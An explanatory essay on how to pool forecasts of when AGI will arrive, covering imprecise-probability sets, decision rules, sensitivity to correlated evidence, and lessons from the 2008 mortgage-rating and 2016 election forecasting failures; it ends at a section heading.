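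A range for the median arrival date of AGI shouldn't be read as the range of dates in which AGI will arrive. The three forecasters give AGI only a 46% to 61% chance of arriving between 2032 and 2041, and so does every distribution in their convex hull. But the box allows any probability from 0% to 93%. For example, it includes a distribution with a 50% chance of AGI by 2032, no chance over the next nine years, and a 50% chance after that, which is unlike any of the three forecasts. A box is fine for questions about a single deadline, but the hull is necessary for questions about a period between two dates.

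### The case for reporting a set

Two poolers who disagree about weights can still agree on the hull, because it includes the result of every choice of weights. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana also defend it as a better form of consensus, using an argument from the philosopher Isaac Levi. People starting a joint inquiry find common ground by suspending judgement on whatever they dispute, and by the end they may agree because of what they have learned. If A and C settle on an average of 60%, they reach neither kind of agreement, because they have adopted a number that neither of them believed, without learning anything about AGI. They do share the view that the probability is at least 50% and at most 70%.

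The hull also avoids the two inconsistencies of averaging described earlier. Unlike the linear pool, it gives the same result whether the pooler combines the forecasts before or after an update on shared evidence. In the earlier example of two forecasters at 20% and 60%, updating the 20–60% range gives 50–86%, which is also the range between the two updated forecasts. Unlike the logarithmic pool, the hull doesn't depend on how the pooler divides up the years, so if every forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2035, the hull does too. Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove that the hull always has both properties.

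Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, also argue that averaging can make irrelevant evidence look relevant. Suppose one meteorologist gives a 40% chance of rain tomorrow and a 20% chance that a biased coin lands heads today. Another gives 55% and 60%. Both think the coin has nothing to do with the weather. Averaging their joint forecasts gives a 40% chance of heads and a 20.5% chance of heads and rain together. Under the average, the chance of rain is therefore 47.5% before the flip but about 51% if the coin lands heads. Someone who trusted the average would pay to see the coin before planning a picnic, although both meteorologists think that would waste money.

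The hull contains this average, so Elkin and Wheeler think a pooler should be free to report only the original forecasts. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that the hull's range for rain is 40% to 55% whether or not anyone has seen the coin. The hull and the set of original forecasts give the same lower and upper probability for every event, so choosing between them doesn't affect the ranges in a published forecast, though it can affect decisions.

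### Outliers and large crowds

One forecaster can make the envelope almost useless. If the third date forecaster's mean were 2080 instead of 2041, the range for the median would run from 2032 to 2080, but the linear pool's median would move only a year later. Elkin and Pettigrew warn that an expert who knows how the forecasts will be pooled could deliberately submit an extreme one, stretching the group's range to about 1% to 99%. The pooler can reduce such a person's influence on the envelope only by excluding them.

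Stewart and Ojea Quintana answer this kind of worry by saying that people needn't seek common ground with everyone. But leaving someone out amounts to giving them a weight of zero, so the pooler is again making the judgements that the set was meant to avoid. A pooler could instead report the range of the middle 80% of forecasters, which limits the effect of a single outlier in a large group. This helps only if forecasters at the extremes are more often wrong than unusually well informed.

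The statistician Robert Nau raised a related objection. Adding opinions to such a set can widen it but never narrow it, and he argued that a larger group should sometimes give a more precise answer. Suppose forecasters' median dates are a random sample from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 years. The expected gap between the earliest and latest medians is about 15 years for 10 forecasters, 25 years for 100 and 32 years for 1,000. The underlying disagreement is the same in each case, so the width of an envelope means little unless the reader knows how many forecasters it covers.

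Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that larger groups should expect to find less common ground, and that a group should reduce its uncertainty by gathering evidence, not by pooling. This is a reasonable answer for a panel about to do research together, but it doesn't help someone who has a thousand forecasts and must plan this year.

Sets are also hard to score. Elkin and Pettigrew explain that no measure of accuracy for sets can reward honesty as reliably as the Brier score does for single probabilities. Under any such measure, some sets count as worse than an alternative even when judged by the probabilities they contain. A pooler who replaces probabilities with ranges in a forecasting tournament therefore can't expect the incentives to work as before.

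### Learning can widen the range or leave it unchanged

Suppose two forecasters both give AGI by the end of 2035 a 50% chance, but disagree about what it would mean if a leading AI company dismissed many of its researchers next year. One thinks dismissals would be twice as likely if AGI were coming by the end of 2035 as if it weren't, because AI would be replacing the researchers. The other thinks they would be half as likely, because dismissals would show that money was running out.

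| | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| If the company dismisses researchers | 67% | 33% | 33% to 67% |
| If it does not | 33% | 67% | 33% to 67% |

(The last row assumes that the first forecaster puts the chance of dismissals at 2/3 if AGI is coming and 1/3 if not, and that the second reverses these figures.) The range widens whether or not the dismissals happen, an effect called dilation. The philosopher Roger White considers this a serious fault. If the group already knows that its range will be 33% to 67% next year, reporting exactly 50% today seems odd.

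The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that every member of such a group has updated correctly. The last two rows have the same range but different sets, because the two forecasters have swapped ends of the range. Dilation reveals that they disagree about how to interpret evidence, which their matching forecasts concealed. This could easily happen with AGI, since people often draw opposite conclusions from the same news. A pooler can check for such disagreement in advance by asking forecasters how particular events would change their forecasts.

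The range can also fail to respond to evidence, a problem called inertia. Suppose everyone agrees that new evidence is four times as probable if AGI arrives by the end of 2035 as if it doesn't. A range of 10% to 90% then becomes 31% to 97%, but a range of 0% to 100% stays the same, because evidence can't change a probability of 0% or 100%. Walley accepted that people who start with no views can't learn, and noted that a range slightly narrower than 0% to 100% can still lead to reasonable conclusions. The Encyclopedia also describes a proposal to drop distributions that gave very low probabilities to what was later observed. For AGI, the simplest precaution is to ask anyone who gives 0% or 100% whether they are really certain.

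### Choosing an action

A set of distributions doesn't determine a decision by itself. Suppose a ministry has three options for the years to 2035, and its advisers put the probability of AGI by then at 50% to 70%. The options' values are in arbitrary units.

| Option | Value if AGI arrives | Value if it does not | Expected value at 50% | At 60% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full programme | 100 | 0 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
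| Small programme | 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Wait | 0 | 150 | 75 | 60 | 45 |

A cautious ministry can choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest values are 50 for the full programme, 57 for the small one and 45 for waiting, so it would choose the small programme. This rule, which decision theorists call Γ-maximin, uses only the most pessimistic distribution for each option.

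A less cautious ministry can take a weighted average of each option's lowest and highest expected values. With weight w on the lowest, the full programme scores 70 − 20w, waiting scores 75 − 30w, and the small programme scores 57. Waiting is best if w is below 0.5, the full programme if w is between 0.5 and 0.65, and the small programme if w is above 0.65. The ministry no longer has to weight its advisers, but it still has to choose w, which reflects its own pessimism and determines which option is best here.

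A ministry that wants to avoid such a choice can keep only the options that are best under at least one distribution in the set, which Levi called E-admissible. This rule excludes the small programme, because at every probability at least one of the other options is worth 60 or more. The small programme is the only option the rule excludes, and it is the one that worst-case reasoning recommends. The ministry must still find another way to choose between the full programme and waiting, such as considering whether it can reverse the decision later.

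Elkin and Pettigrew describe a more lenient rule, maximality, which excludes an option only if a single alternative beats it under every distribution. The small programme passes because it beats the full programme at 50% and beats waiting at 70%.

Using the hull instead of the original forecasts can change which options are E-admissible. Suppose the small programme is worth 63 and the only advisers are A, at 50%, and C, at 70%. A favours waiting and C favours the full programme, but the small programme is best at their average of 60%, so it is E-admissible for the hull and not for the original pair. Kyburg and Pittarelli, in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (1992), make the general point that some options are admissible only because of the added averages. The worst-case rule and the weighted rule each give the same answer with either set, because an option's highest and lowest expected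 values always occur at original forecasts.

Using a set of distributions can also lead to bad choices when decisions are made one at a time, a problem the philosopher Adam Elga illustrated with a pair of bets. Suppose the probability of AGI by the end of 2035 ranges from 30% to 70% across the set. Project X loses 10 if AGI arrives by then and gains 15 otherwise, and project Y does the opposite. At worst, each has an expected value of −2.5, so a ministry that considered only worst cases and judged each project separately would reject both, even though together they gain 5 whether or not AGI arrives. A ministry that uses sets should therefore compare whole plans rather than single projects.

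### Why the envelope doesn't cover dependence

The envelope for A, B and C runs from 50% to 70%, so it excludes 89%, the correct answer if their evidence is conditionally independent. The range covers only uncertainty about which of the three to believe, though readers might assume it covers everything the pooler didn't know.

The problem is worse when forecasters agree. If two forecasters start at 40% and both move to 60%, the envelope is the single number 60%. That is right if they saw the same evidence, but if their evidence is conditionally independent, the right answer is 77%. An envelope can therefore have no width even when the uncertainty about dependence is large.

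Elkin and Wheeler defend staying inside the range. They argue that a doctor who is 97% sure that a dose is correct would be unreasonable to become more confident on hearing that a colleague is 96% sure, since the colleague is slightly less confident. Their argument is convincing in their setting, where the two people have the same evidence by definition. But if the doctors had run separate tests, like the earlier pair with the MRI scan and the blood test, both could be right to become more confident.

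Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a theorem showing that for any forecast outside the convex hull, there is an alternative that every forecaster expects to be more accurate. A, B and C would all expect 70% to score better than 89%, for example. This doesn't show that the envelope is the better answer, because each of them is judging with only part of the evidence. If their evidence were conditionally independent and they shared it, they would all move to 89% and expect that to score best.

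*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example in which two calibrated forecasters agree and are both far from the truth. The example divides a long run of days into three equal periods.

| | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1's chance of rain | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Expert 2's chance of rain | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| How often it rains | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

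The last row follows from calibration alone. Expert 2 says 2/3 only in the first third, so it must rain on 2/3 of those days. Expert 1 says 1/3 throughout the first two thirds, so it must rain on 1/3 of those days. Those two counts of rainy days are equal, so no rain falls in the middle third. Both experts say 1/3 there, so the envelope contains only 1/3, yet it never rains.

Calibration doesn't usually determine the answer so completely. Guo and colleagues therefore consider the whole set of answers consistent with it. Let f(e) be the share of days on which the experts give a particular combination of forecasts e, and let r(e) be the unknown frequency of rain on those days. If an expert sometimes says q, calibration requires

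Σ f(e)r(e) = q Σ f(e)

where both sums cover all the combinations in which that expert says q. There is one such equation for every forecast that each expert gives, and every r(e) must be between 0 and 1.

In another of their examples, one expert says 1/3 or 2/3 and the other says 1/6 or 3/4. Solving the equations gives these ranges.

| Forecasts | Share of days | Envelope | Consistent with calibration | If conditionally independent |
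|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% and 17% | 26% | 17% to 33% | 0% to 27% | 9% |
| 33% and 75% | 24% | 33% to 75% | 40% to 70% | 60% |
| 67% and 17% | 17% | 17% to 67% | 0% to 43% | 29% |
| 67% and 75% | 33% | 67% to 75% | 79% to 100% | 86% |

When the experts say 67% and 75%, calibration implies that the true frequency must be at least 79%, whatever the dependence between their evidence. The envelope therefore doesn't overlap with the range that calibration allows. The four ranges are also linked, so fixing the frequency in one row determines it in the others.

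Guo and colleagues then look for the decisions with the best guaranteed payoff across this set. If the experts are exactly calibrated, the guaranteed payoff is at least as good as the best single expert's forecasts could achieve. In this example, where payoffs can reach 3 a day, the guarantee is 1.64 a day, compared with 1.67 for someone who knows that the evidence is conditionally independent. Knowing the dependence therefore adds very little here once the pooler knows how often each combination of forecasts occurs.

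A pooler of AGI forecasts doesn't know how often each combination of forecasts occurs. Guo and colleagues show that a decision-maker can learn these frequencies from past forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but this requires many forecasts about many separate events. Monthly updates from the same forecasters about AGI by the end of 2035 don't count, because they all concern the same event. If the frequencies are unknown, calibration allows any probability of AGI given one particular combination of forecasts, such as 50%, 60% and 70%. The pooler would also have to assume that the forecasters are calibrated about AGI. A pooler who wants a set that covers unknown dependence therefore has to build it by varying the assumed dependence.

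## How can a pooled forecast show its sensitivity to dependence?

A pooler who can't estimate the dependence between forecasts can calculate the pooled forecast several times, assuming a different amount of dependence each time, and publish all the results. Unlike the envelope, this range can include the result for independent evidence. It shows readers how much the pooled forecast changes with an assumption that nobody can check. But the range is useful only if its limits are realistic. Both the agencies that rated mortgage securities before 2008 and some forecasters of the 2016 US election assumed far too little dependence.

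### A bound on dependence

*Combining forecasts in the presence of ambiguity over correlation structures* (Levy and Razin, 2022) limits dependence with a single number, a. Suppose that AGI arrives by the end of 2035, and let λ₁ be the probability of the forecasters' combined evidence, divided by what that probability would be if their evidence were conditionally independent. Let λ₀ be the same ratio if AGI does not arrive by then. The pooler assumes that both ratios are between 1/a and a. If a is 1, the evidence is conditionally independent. If a is 2, the combined evidence is at least half and at most twice as probable as it would be under conditional independence.

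The effect on the forecast follows from Bayes' rule:

pooled odds = starting odds × P(all the evidence | AGI) / P(all the evidence | no AGI)

Each of these two probabilities equals the product of the forecasters' separate probabilities, multiplied by λ₁ or λ₀. Without the λs, the formula is the independence rule, so

pooled odds = independence odds × λ₁/λ₀

The last ratio ranges from 1/a², when λ₁ is 1/a and λ₀ is a, to a², when λ₁ is a and λ₀ is 1/a. The pooled odds therefore lie between the independence odds divided by a² and the independence odds multiplied by a². Levy and Razin also prove that every value in between is possible, by constructing an information structure that produces it.

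For A, B and C, who started at 40% and now say 50%, 60% and 70%, the independence odds are 7.875.

| Dependence bound a | Lowest pooled probability | Highest pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 89% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 95% |
| 2 | 66% | 97% |
| 3 | 47% | 99% |

The range includes the 60% average only when a reaches about 2.3, so anyone who thinks averaging might be right has to accept a range of at least 60% to 98%.

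Ignoring dependence could make the odds wrong by a factor of at most a². Translating a into an amount of overlap is harder. Suppose that if AGI is coming, A and B each have a 50% chance of seeing a certain kind of evidence. If they see it independently, both see it 25% of the time, and a bound of a = 2 allows anything from 12.5% to 50%. At 50%, the overlap is complete, because each sees the evidence whenever the other does. But if each has only a 10% chance of seeing it, independence implies that both see it 1% of the time and complete overlap implies 10%, which the same bound excludes.

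Overlap changes the pooled forecast only if it differs between the two outcomes. If shared sources make the evidence twice as likely to coincide whether or not AGI arrives, λ₁ and λ₀ cancel and the independence rule is right. The low end of the range describes forecasters who are more likely to all be encouraged when AGI is not coming, perhaps because they trust the same benchmark and it sometimes gives false alarms.

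A single forecast has no such range, because there is no other forecast for it to depend on. C alone gives 70%. Adding B, with a bound of 2, gives a range of 57% to 95%, so a second opinion can leave the pooler less certain. Reading the forecasters' explanations doesn't eliminate the range. Levy and Razin show that a pooler who knows what each forecaster saw, and how reliable that evidence is on its own, still has a range of possible answers, though it may be narrower.

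For a yes/no decision, the bound also keeps every forecast in use, unlike the best-source rule of de Oliveira and colleagues.

### Large crowds overwhelm a fixed bound

Levy and Razin warn that any fixed bound stops mattering when many forecasts agree. Each new forecast multiplies the odds calculated under independence, but the bound can divide those odds by at most a². This table shows the effect when every forecaster starts at 40% and moves to 60%.

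| Number of forecasters | Independence rule | Range if a = 3 | Bound needed to include 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 46% to 99% | 2.25 |
| 5 | 97% | 81% to 99.7% | 5.1 |
| 10 | 99.95% | 99.6% to 99.995% | 38 |
| 20 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 2,217 |

If all ten forecasters saw the same evidence, the right answer is 60%, but a pooler who used a bound of 3 would report a range that starts at 99.6%. That range is close to the answer that ignores dependence, even though it appears to allow for it. To keep 60% in the range, the bound must be multiplied by 1.5 for each new forecaster.

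Levy and Razin describe investors who see one another's choices and assume the worst dependence their bound allows. If there are enough other investors and they are slightly optimistic on average, even the most cautious investor puts more money into the risky asset. Someone pooling forecasts from a crowd as large as Metaculus's would be in the same position, so a fixed bound suits only a small panel.

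### Varying one number

A simpler method is to compute the generalised logarithmic pool described earlier for several values of w, the factor that multiplies the forecasters' updates in log-odds. With k forecasters, w ranges from 1/k, which gives the geometric mean of odds, to 1, which gives the independence rule.

The group is equivalent to k times w independent forecasters, which makes the factor w easy to interpret. In Neyman's model of normally distributed signals, each value of w corresponds to one common correlation.

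| Common correlation | A, B and C are worth | Pooled forecast for A, B and C | Ten forecasters who all moved from 40% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 forecasters | 89% | 99.95% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 78% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 70% | 74% |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 64% | 65% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 60% |

The pooled forecast changes most over the first quarter of the correlation scale. For A, B and C, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.25 lowers the forecast by 11 points, while raising it from 0.75 to 1 lowers it by only 4. A pooler should therefore put more effort into distinguishing slight overlap between forecasters from none than into distinguishing heavy overlap from complete overlap.

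A fixed correlation also works better than a fixed a for large groups of forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, a group of any size counts for no more than two independent forecasters, so if the group moved from 40% to 60%, the pooled forecast cannot exceed 77%.

This method has two weaknesses. First, a factor between 1/k and 1 covers only dependence that makes evidence repetitive. Complementary evidence, which the upper half of Levy and Razin's range allows for, would need a factor above 1. Second, the answer depends on the starting probability, except when w is 1/k. If A, B and C had started at 20% instead of 40%, the independence rule would give 98%, and if they had started at 50% it would give 78%, while the average is 60% in every case. A pooler should therefore vary the starting probability too.

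For dates, the pooler can vary the common correlation in the earlier model of correlated errors. Magnus and Vasnev (2023) show in *On the uncertainty of a combined forecast* that assuming zero correlation can make the bands around a combined forecast much too narrow. They use this to explain why the Bank of Japan's forecasts often look more precise than they are, and find that reasonable bands usually require a correlation above 0.7. Their evidence comes from economics, but it is a good reason to test correlations above 0.5 for AGI too.

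If the errors aren't normally distributed, the pooler can use a copula, a formula that joins separate distributions with a chosen amount of dependence. The usual method draws correlated normal variables, converts each to a percentile, and takes the value at that percentile of the corresponding distribution. A long tail of late dates then keeps its shape whatever the correlation. Karagedikli, Vahey and Wakerly (2019) combine economic forecasts with a copula whose correlations they estimate from data. A pooler of AGI forecasts would have to try several correlations instead.

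### A band around the date curve

For the three date forecasters from earlier, with equal weights, a flat prior and a common correlation ρ, the pooled forecast has a mean of 2036 and a standard deviation of

5 × √((1 + 2ρ)/3)

which rises from 2.9 years when ρ is 0 to 5 years when ρ is 1. Each value of ρ gives a cumulative curve, and the curves together form a band. The last column instead takes the curve for independent evidence and multiplies and divides its odds by a² at each date.

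| AGI by | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 | Dependence bound a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 12% | 7% | 2% | 0.5% to 7% |
| 2033 | 27% | 23% | 15% | 4% to 41% |
| 2036 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% to 80% |
| 2039 | 73% | 77% | 85% | 59% to 96% |
| 2042 | 88% | 93% | 98% | 93% to 99.5% |

Varying ρ changes only how spread out the dates are, so the curves all cross at the median, 2036, and the band between them has no width there. A reader might conclude that the median is certain, when it stays fixed only because dependence can't affect it in this model. If the model used a starting distribution centred on 2060 with a standard deviation of 20 years, the median would move from 2036 when ρ is 1 to 2035 when ρ is 0.

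A bound of 2 gives a very wide band for middle dates but a narrow one for early and late dates, where the independence rule's probabilities are so extreme that quadrupling the odds barely changes them. The band's highest figure for 2030 is 7%, below the 12% for completely correlated errors. Varying ρ is therefore the safer of the two methods here for questions about whether AGI could arrive very soon.

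To use the factor w, the pooler treats each date as a separate yes/no question and needs a starting probability for each. The resulting curve can wrongly fall as the date gets later. Suppose that over one year the starting odds rise by 10% and each of three forecasters' odds rise by 5%. Under the independence rule the pooled odds change by a factor of 1.05³/1.1², or 0.96, so AGI would seem less likely to have arrived by the later date. Pooling the whole distributions with the same factor avoids this.

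These figures are all conditional on AGI arriving. If the pooler gives that an 80% chance, they should multiply every figure in the ρ columns by 0.8. The calculation of the dependence bound should instead include "never" as a possible outcome from the start, because dependence also affects the probability of "never".

### The most likely explanation

*A maximum likelihood approach to combining forecasts* (Levy and Razin, 2021) proposes choosing one information structure instead of reporting a range. The pooler finds the structure that makes the observed forecasts most probable, then uses the answer it implies. For a yes/no question, the pooler adopts the highest forecast if all are above the starting probability, and the lowest if all are below it. If forecasts fall on both sides, the pooler applies the independence rule to the highest and lowest and ignores the rest.

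For A, B and C, this gives C's 70%. C's evidence is 3.5 times as probable if AGI arrives by 2035 as if it doesn't, so its probability is at most 100% if AGI arrives and at most 1/3.5, or 29%, if it doesn't. With a 40% starting probability of AGI, the overall probability of C making this forecast is therefore at most 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.29 = 57%. The three forecasts together can't be more probable than C's alone. Their joint probability can also be 57% if A and B see their weaker evidence whenever C sees C's, in which case A and B add nothing to C's forecast.

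If a fourth forecaster said 20%, the pooled forecast would fall to 47%. A hundred more forecasters who said 60% would then have no effect. The method is therefore very vulnerable to overconfidence, because one reckless forecaster on each side can determine the answer.

The method also chooses heavy dependence on weak grounds. If A, B and C had conditionally independent evidence that was equally certain to appear when AGI was coming, the probability of their forecasts would be 45%, compared with 57% under heavy dependence. That difference is hardly enough to dismiss independence. The 70% is more useful as the result for one scenario within a range, where C has seen everything A and B have.

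Treating agreement as a sign of dependence is sound. Levy and Razin mention a rule in Talmudic law under which a defendant goes free if the judges convict unanimously, but not if only a majority convict. One explanation is that unanimity among many judges probably means that something other than the evidence influenced them all. Someone pooling AGI forecasts has a similar reason to raise the assumed correlation when the forecasts converge.

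### Mortgage securities before 2008

A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, pools loans or bonds and sells claims on them that are ranked by who gets paid first. The junior claims absorb the first losses, so the senior ones can be much safer than the underlying debt. How much safer depends on whether the loans or bonds default together.

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) gives an example with two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, and a senior claim that fails only if both default. If the defaults have correlation ρ, the senior claim fails with probability 0.01 + 0.09ρ, which is 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 1. Assuming independence makes the senior claim look a tenth as likely to fail as either bond, in the same way that it turns three moderate AGI forecasts into 89%.

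The rating agency Moody's had too little data on defaults to measure the correlations between securities. A former manager told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that Moody's "made them up" by asking analysts how closely related they thought the securities were. A later version of the model used data from years when house prices were rising and few borrowers fell behind. When prices fell across the country, the securities failed together, and Moody's adopted a correlation two to three times as high as before. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) cite anecdotal evidence that the ratings failed in large part because the agencies relied on models that left out economy-wide correlation.

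Another mistake was misjudging the chance of default. Coval and colleagues simulated CDOs built from the claims of other CDOs, a common practice at the time. Raising the correlation between the original bonds from 0.2 to 0.6 cut the expected payoff of one AAA-rated claim by 25%. Raising the bonds' chance of default from 5% to 10%, with the correlation unchanged, cut it by 50%. For AGI, the equivalent mistake would be to carefully vary the dependence between forecasts while assuming that each forecaster is calibrated.

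A dependence bound might not have helped the agencies. Levy and Razin show that if a claim fails with probability F when the loans are independent, the worst case under the bound is

a²F / (1 + (a² − 1)F)

Suppose a claim fails if at least 15 of 100 loans default, and each loan has a 5% chance of default. If the loans default independently, the probability of failure is 0.014%. A bound of 10 raises this only to 1.3%, but the correct figure is 5% if the loans all default together or not at all. With 1,000 loans and the same 15% threshold, even a bound of 1,000 would leave the probability close to zero. Under any fixed bound, a security would look safer as the number of loans in it grew.

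### The 2016 election

US presidential forecasters combine polls from many states. If the polls' errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and a candidate with small leads in several decisive states is almost certain to win. But if the polls are wrong in the same direction everywhere, the candidate can lose all of those states.

Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, calculated how much the correlation between states' errors mattered, in a passage that Levy and Razin quote. His model would have given Hillary Clinton a 99.8% chance of winning if the errors had been the same overall size but independent between states. With correlated errors, it gave her between 60% and 70% in the last days of the campaign. HuffPost gave her 98%, and Votamatic gave her 88% while warning that a large and consistent polling error could make the difference for Donald Trump. Trump's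 win can't by itself show that any of these forecasts was badly calibrated, but it was at least 150 times as probable under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under the version with independent errors.

The neuroscientist Sam Wang, who ran the Princeton Election Consortium, published a sensitivity analysis two days before the vote. He reduced the problem to one number, the likely size of the error shared by all the polls. He called estimating it "an exercise in judgment, to put it mildly" (Wang 2016, *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*). With Clinton's 2.6-point lead on his measure, his formula gives her these chances of winning.

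| Assumed size of the shared error | Clinton's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 99% |
| 1.1 points | 95% |
| 2.5 points | 81% |
| 5 points | 68% |

Wang wrote that 91% to 93% was about as low as his approach could plausibly go, because he found no precedent for an error of 5 points against the leading candidate. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Final Projections 2016* (2016) gave 93%, using an error of 1.1 points and a slightly smaller lead. After the vote, he concluded in *Looking ahead* (Wang, 2016) that he had misjudged the shared error by a factor of five. His analysis was open and had only one uncertain number, but readers who trusted its limits would still have thought the election was practically decided. He could learn from several past elections, whereas a pooler of AGI forecasts has no past arrivals of AGI to learn from.

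### Choosing the limits

The person who sets the limits largely determines the conclusion, and may have a stake in it. Moody's earned more for rating larger deals, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that some of Moody's technical choices lowered the estimated correlations and so improved the ratings. Griffin and Tang found that a rating agency adjusted its model's results in ways that were hard to explain, and that the CDOs with larger adjustments later performed worse. A lab that wants investment or a campaigner who wants regulation could skew an AGI forecast in the same way. Choosing the limits before calculating the results makes this harder.

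Limits can also be too narrow by accident. Levy and Razin point out that some convenient formulas for joint distributions allow only modest dependence. In one that they use, the correlation cannot exceed 1/3. A pooler who tried every setting of that formula might mistakenly believe they had covered every possibility.

A single correlation can also be right for ordinary outcomes and wrong for extreme ones. *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020) examines a later model that gave Trump only a 60% chance of winning the election in scenarios where he won California, a strongly Democratic state. A Republican who won there would almost certainly win nearly everywhere else. The article suggests that the model produced this result because it added independent errors with wide tails. AGI forecasts might similarly overlap moderately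 in normal times but fail together if, for example, a whole approach to AI stopped improving.

A pooler should start with the whole range from complete overlap to independence, and give a reason for each part they leave out. Limits on this range are easier to discuss as a number of independent forecasters than as a value of *a*. Readers can judge whether A, B and C are worth one and a half independent forecasters or two and a half, and can pick their own row from a table if they disagree with the pooler.

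The most useful figure to add is the correlation at which the decision changes. The ministry that acts only above 75% should act on A, B and C's forecasts if they are worth more than 1.8 independent forecasters, which corresponds to a common correlation below 0.32. The ministry only needs to know which side of 0.32 the correlation is on, so if the whole plausible range is on one side, uncertainty about dependence doesn't affect the decision.

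### When to use probabilities instead

A range doesn't show which of its values are more likely, and readers may treat the middle as the best estimate or the ends as firm limits. A pooler who has real beliefs about the dependence can give each possibility a probability and take the weighted average of the pooled forecasts. Suppose that, having seen the forecasts, the pooler gives a 30% chance to no correlation, 50% to a correlation of 0.5 and 20% to complete overlap. For A, B and C the result is 0.3 × 89% + 0.5 × 70% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 74%.

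The weights have to take account of the forecasts themselves. In the coin example, suppose there was a 50% chance that the two forecasters watched the same flip. They would always agree if they watched the same flip, but only two thirds of the time if they watched different ones. So once both say 2/3, the chance that they watched the same flip rises to 60%. A, B and C gave different forecasts, which counts against complete overlap unless they misjudged the evidence or started from different probabilities.

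This approach suits someone who must enter a single number into a budget or a forecasting tournament and can explain the weights. It is less suitable for a published forecast whose readers disagree about the overlap, because they can't tell from 73% alone that the answer could be 60% or 89%. If the forecast also includes the weights and the separate answers, those readers can substitute their own weights.

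## How often would each rule's date range contain the true date?

A pooled forecast often appears as a range, such as an 80% chance that AGI arrives between 2030 and 2042. Coverage is the share of such ranges that contain the true date, so an 80% range should have 80% coverage. If forecasters state their errors correctly, averaging gives at least 80% coverage for any correlation from 0 to 1, while the independence rule's coverage can fall to 31% with ten forecasters. Averaging does not guarantee this when forecasters are overconfident or share a bias. In fields where outcomes are known, overconfidence is common, and its size largely determines which kind of average works best.

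### Ten forecasters who state their errors correctly

Suppose ten forecasters each give a normal distribution for the date of AGI, with a standard deviation of 5 years. Their errors average zero and really do have a standard deviation of 5 years, and any two forecasters' errors have correlation ρ. With equal weights, every rule centres its range on the average date, and that average has an error with standard deviation

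s = 5 × √((1 + 9ρ)/10)

This is 1.6 years when ρ is 0, 3.7 when it is 0.5 and 5 when it is 1. An 80% range for a normal distribution extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side. If a rule reports a standard deviation of t, its coverage is therefore

2Φ(1.28t/s) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution.

The independence rule with a flat prior always gives a standard deviation of 5/√10, or 1.6 years, so its range extends 2.0 years to each side. When ρ is 0.5, those 2.0 years are only 0.55 of the true standard deviation, so the range contains the true date 42% of the time. The logarithmic pool and quantile averaging always give a standard deviation of 5 years, so their ranges extend 6.4 years to each side.

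The linear pool's variance includes the variance of the forecasters' means, which averages 25 × (1 − ρ) × 9/10. When ρ is 0.5, this adds 11.25, so the pool's variance is 36.25 and its range extends 7.7 years to each side. These results are approximate because the calculation treats the linear pool as normal and uses the average spread.

| Rule | Coverage if ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
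| Independence rule | 80% | 42% | 31% |
| Logarithmic pool, quantile averaging | nearly 100% | 92% | 80% |
| Linear pool | nearly 100% | 96% | 80% |

The averages all match when ρ is 1 because the ten forecasts are then identical. When ρ is 0.5, a pooler who knew the correlation would report a range extending 4.8 years to each side. The logarithmic pool's range is about a third wider, and the linear pool's is about 60% wider.

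Adding forecasters makes the independence rule worse. With a hundred forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, its coverage falls to 14%, while the logarithmic pool's stays at 93%.

### Overconfidence and shared bias

Now suppose each forecaster states a standard deviation of 2.5 years, when the correct figure is still 5. Or suppose they state the correct standard deviation, but all overlook something that makes every forecast 5 years too late.

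| Situation | Independence rule | Logarithmic pool, quantile averaging | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated errors halved, ρ = 0.5 | 22% | 61% | 85% |
| Stated errors halved, ρ = 1 | 16% | 48% | 48% |
| All 5 years too late, ρ = 0.5 | 18% | 65% | 77% |
| All 5 years too late, ρ = 1 | 20% | 60% | 60% |

When ρ is 1, every forecaster gives the same forecast, so each average returns that forecast, including its faults. The linear pool's range contains the true date more often when ρ is 0.5, because disagreement among the forecasters widens it.

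A correlation of 1 also means that all the forecasters are wrong in the same direction, but the averages' ranges still contain the true date 80% of the time if the stated errors are correct, because each forecaster's own range already allows for the shared error. A bias that nobody has allowed for reduces coverage under every rule.

A pooler who suspects such a bias can widen the range. If the whole field's typical bias is 5 years in either direction, the pooler can add its square, 25, to the logarithmic pool's variance, which is also 25. The range then extends 9.1 years to each side and contains the true date 80% of the time when ρ is 1 and about 85% of the time when ρ is 0.5. The 5-year figure is a judgement, as was Wang's 2016 estimate of the shared polling error.

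### Expert panels

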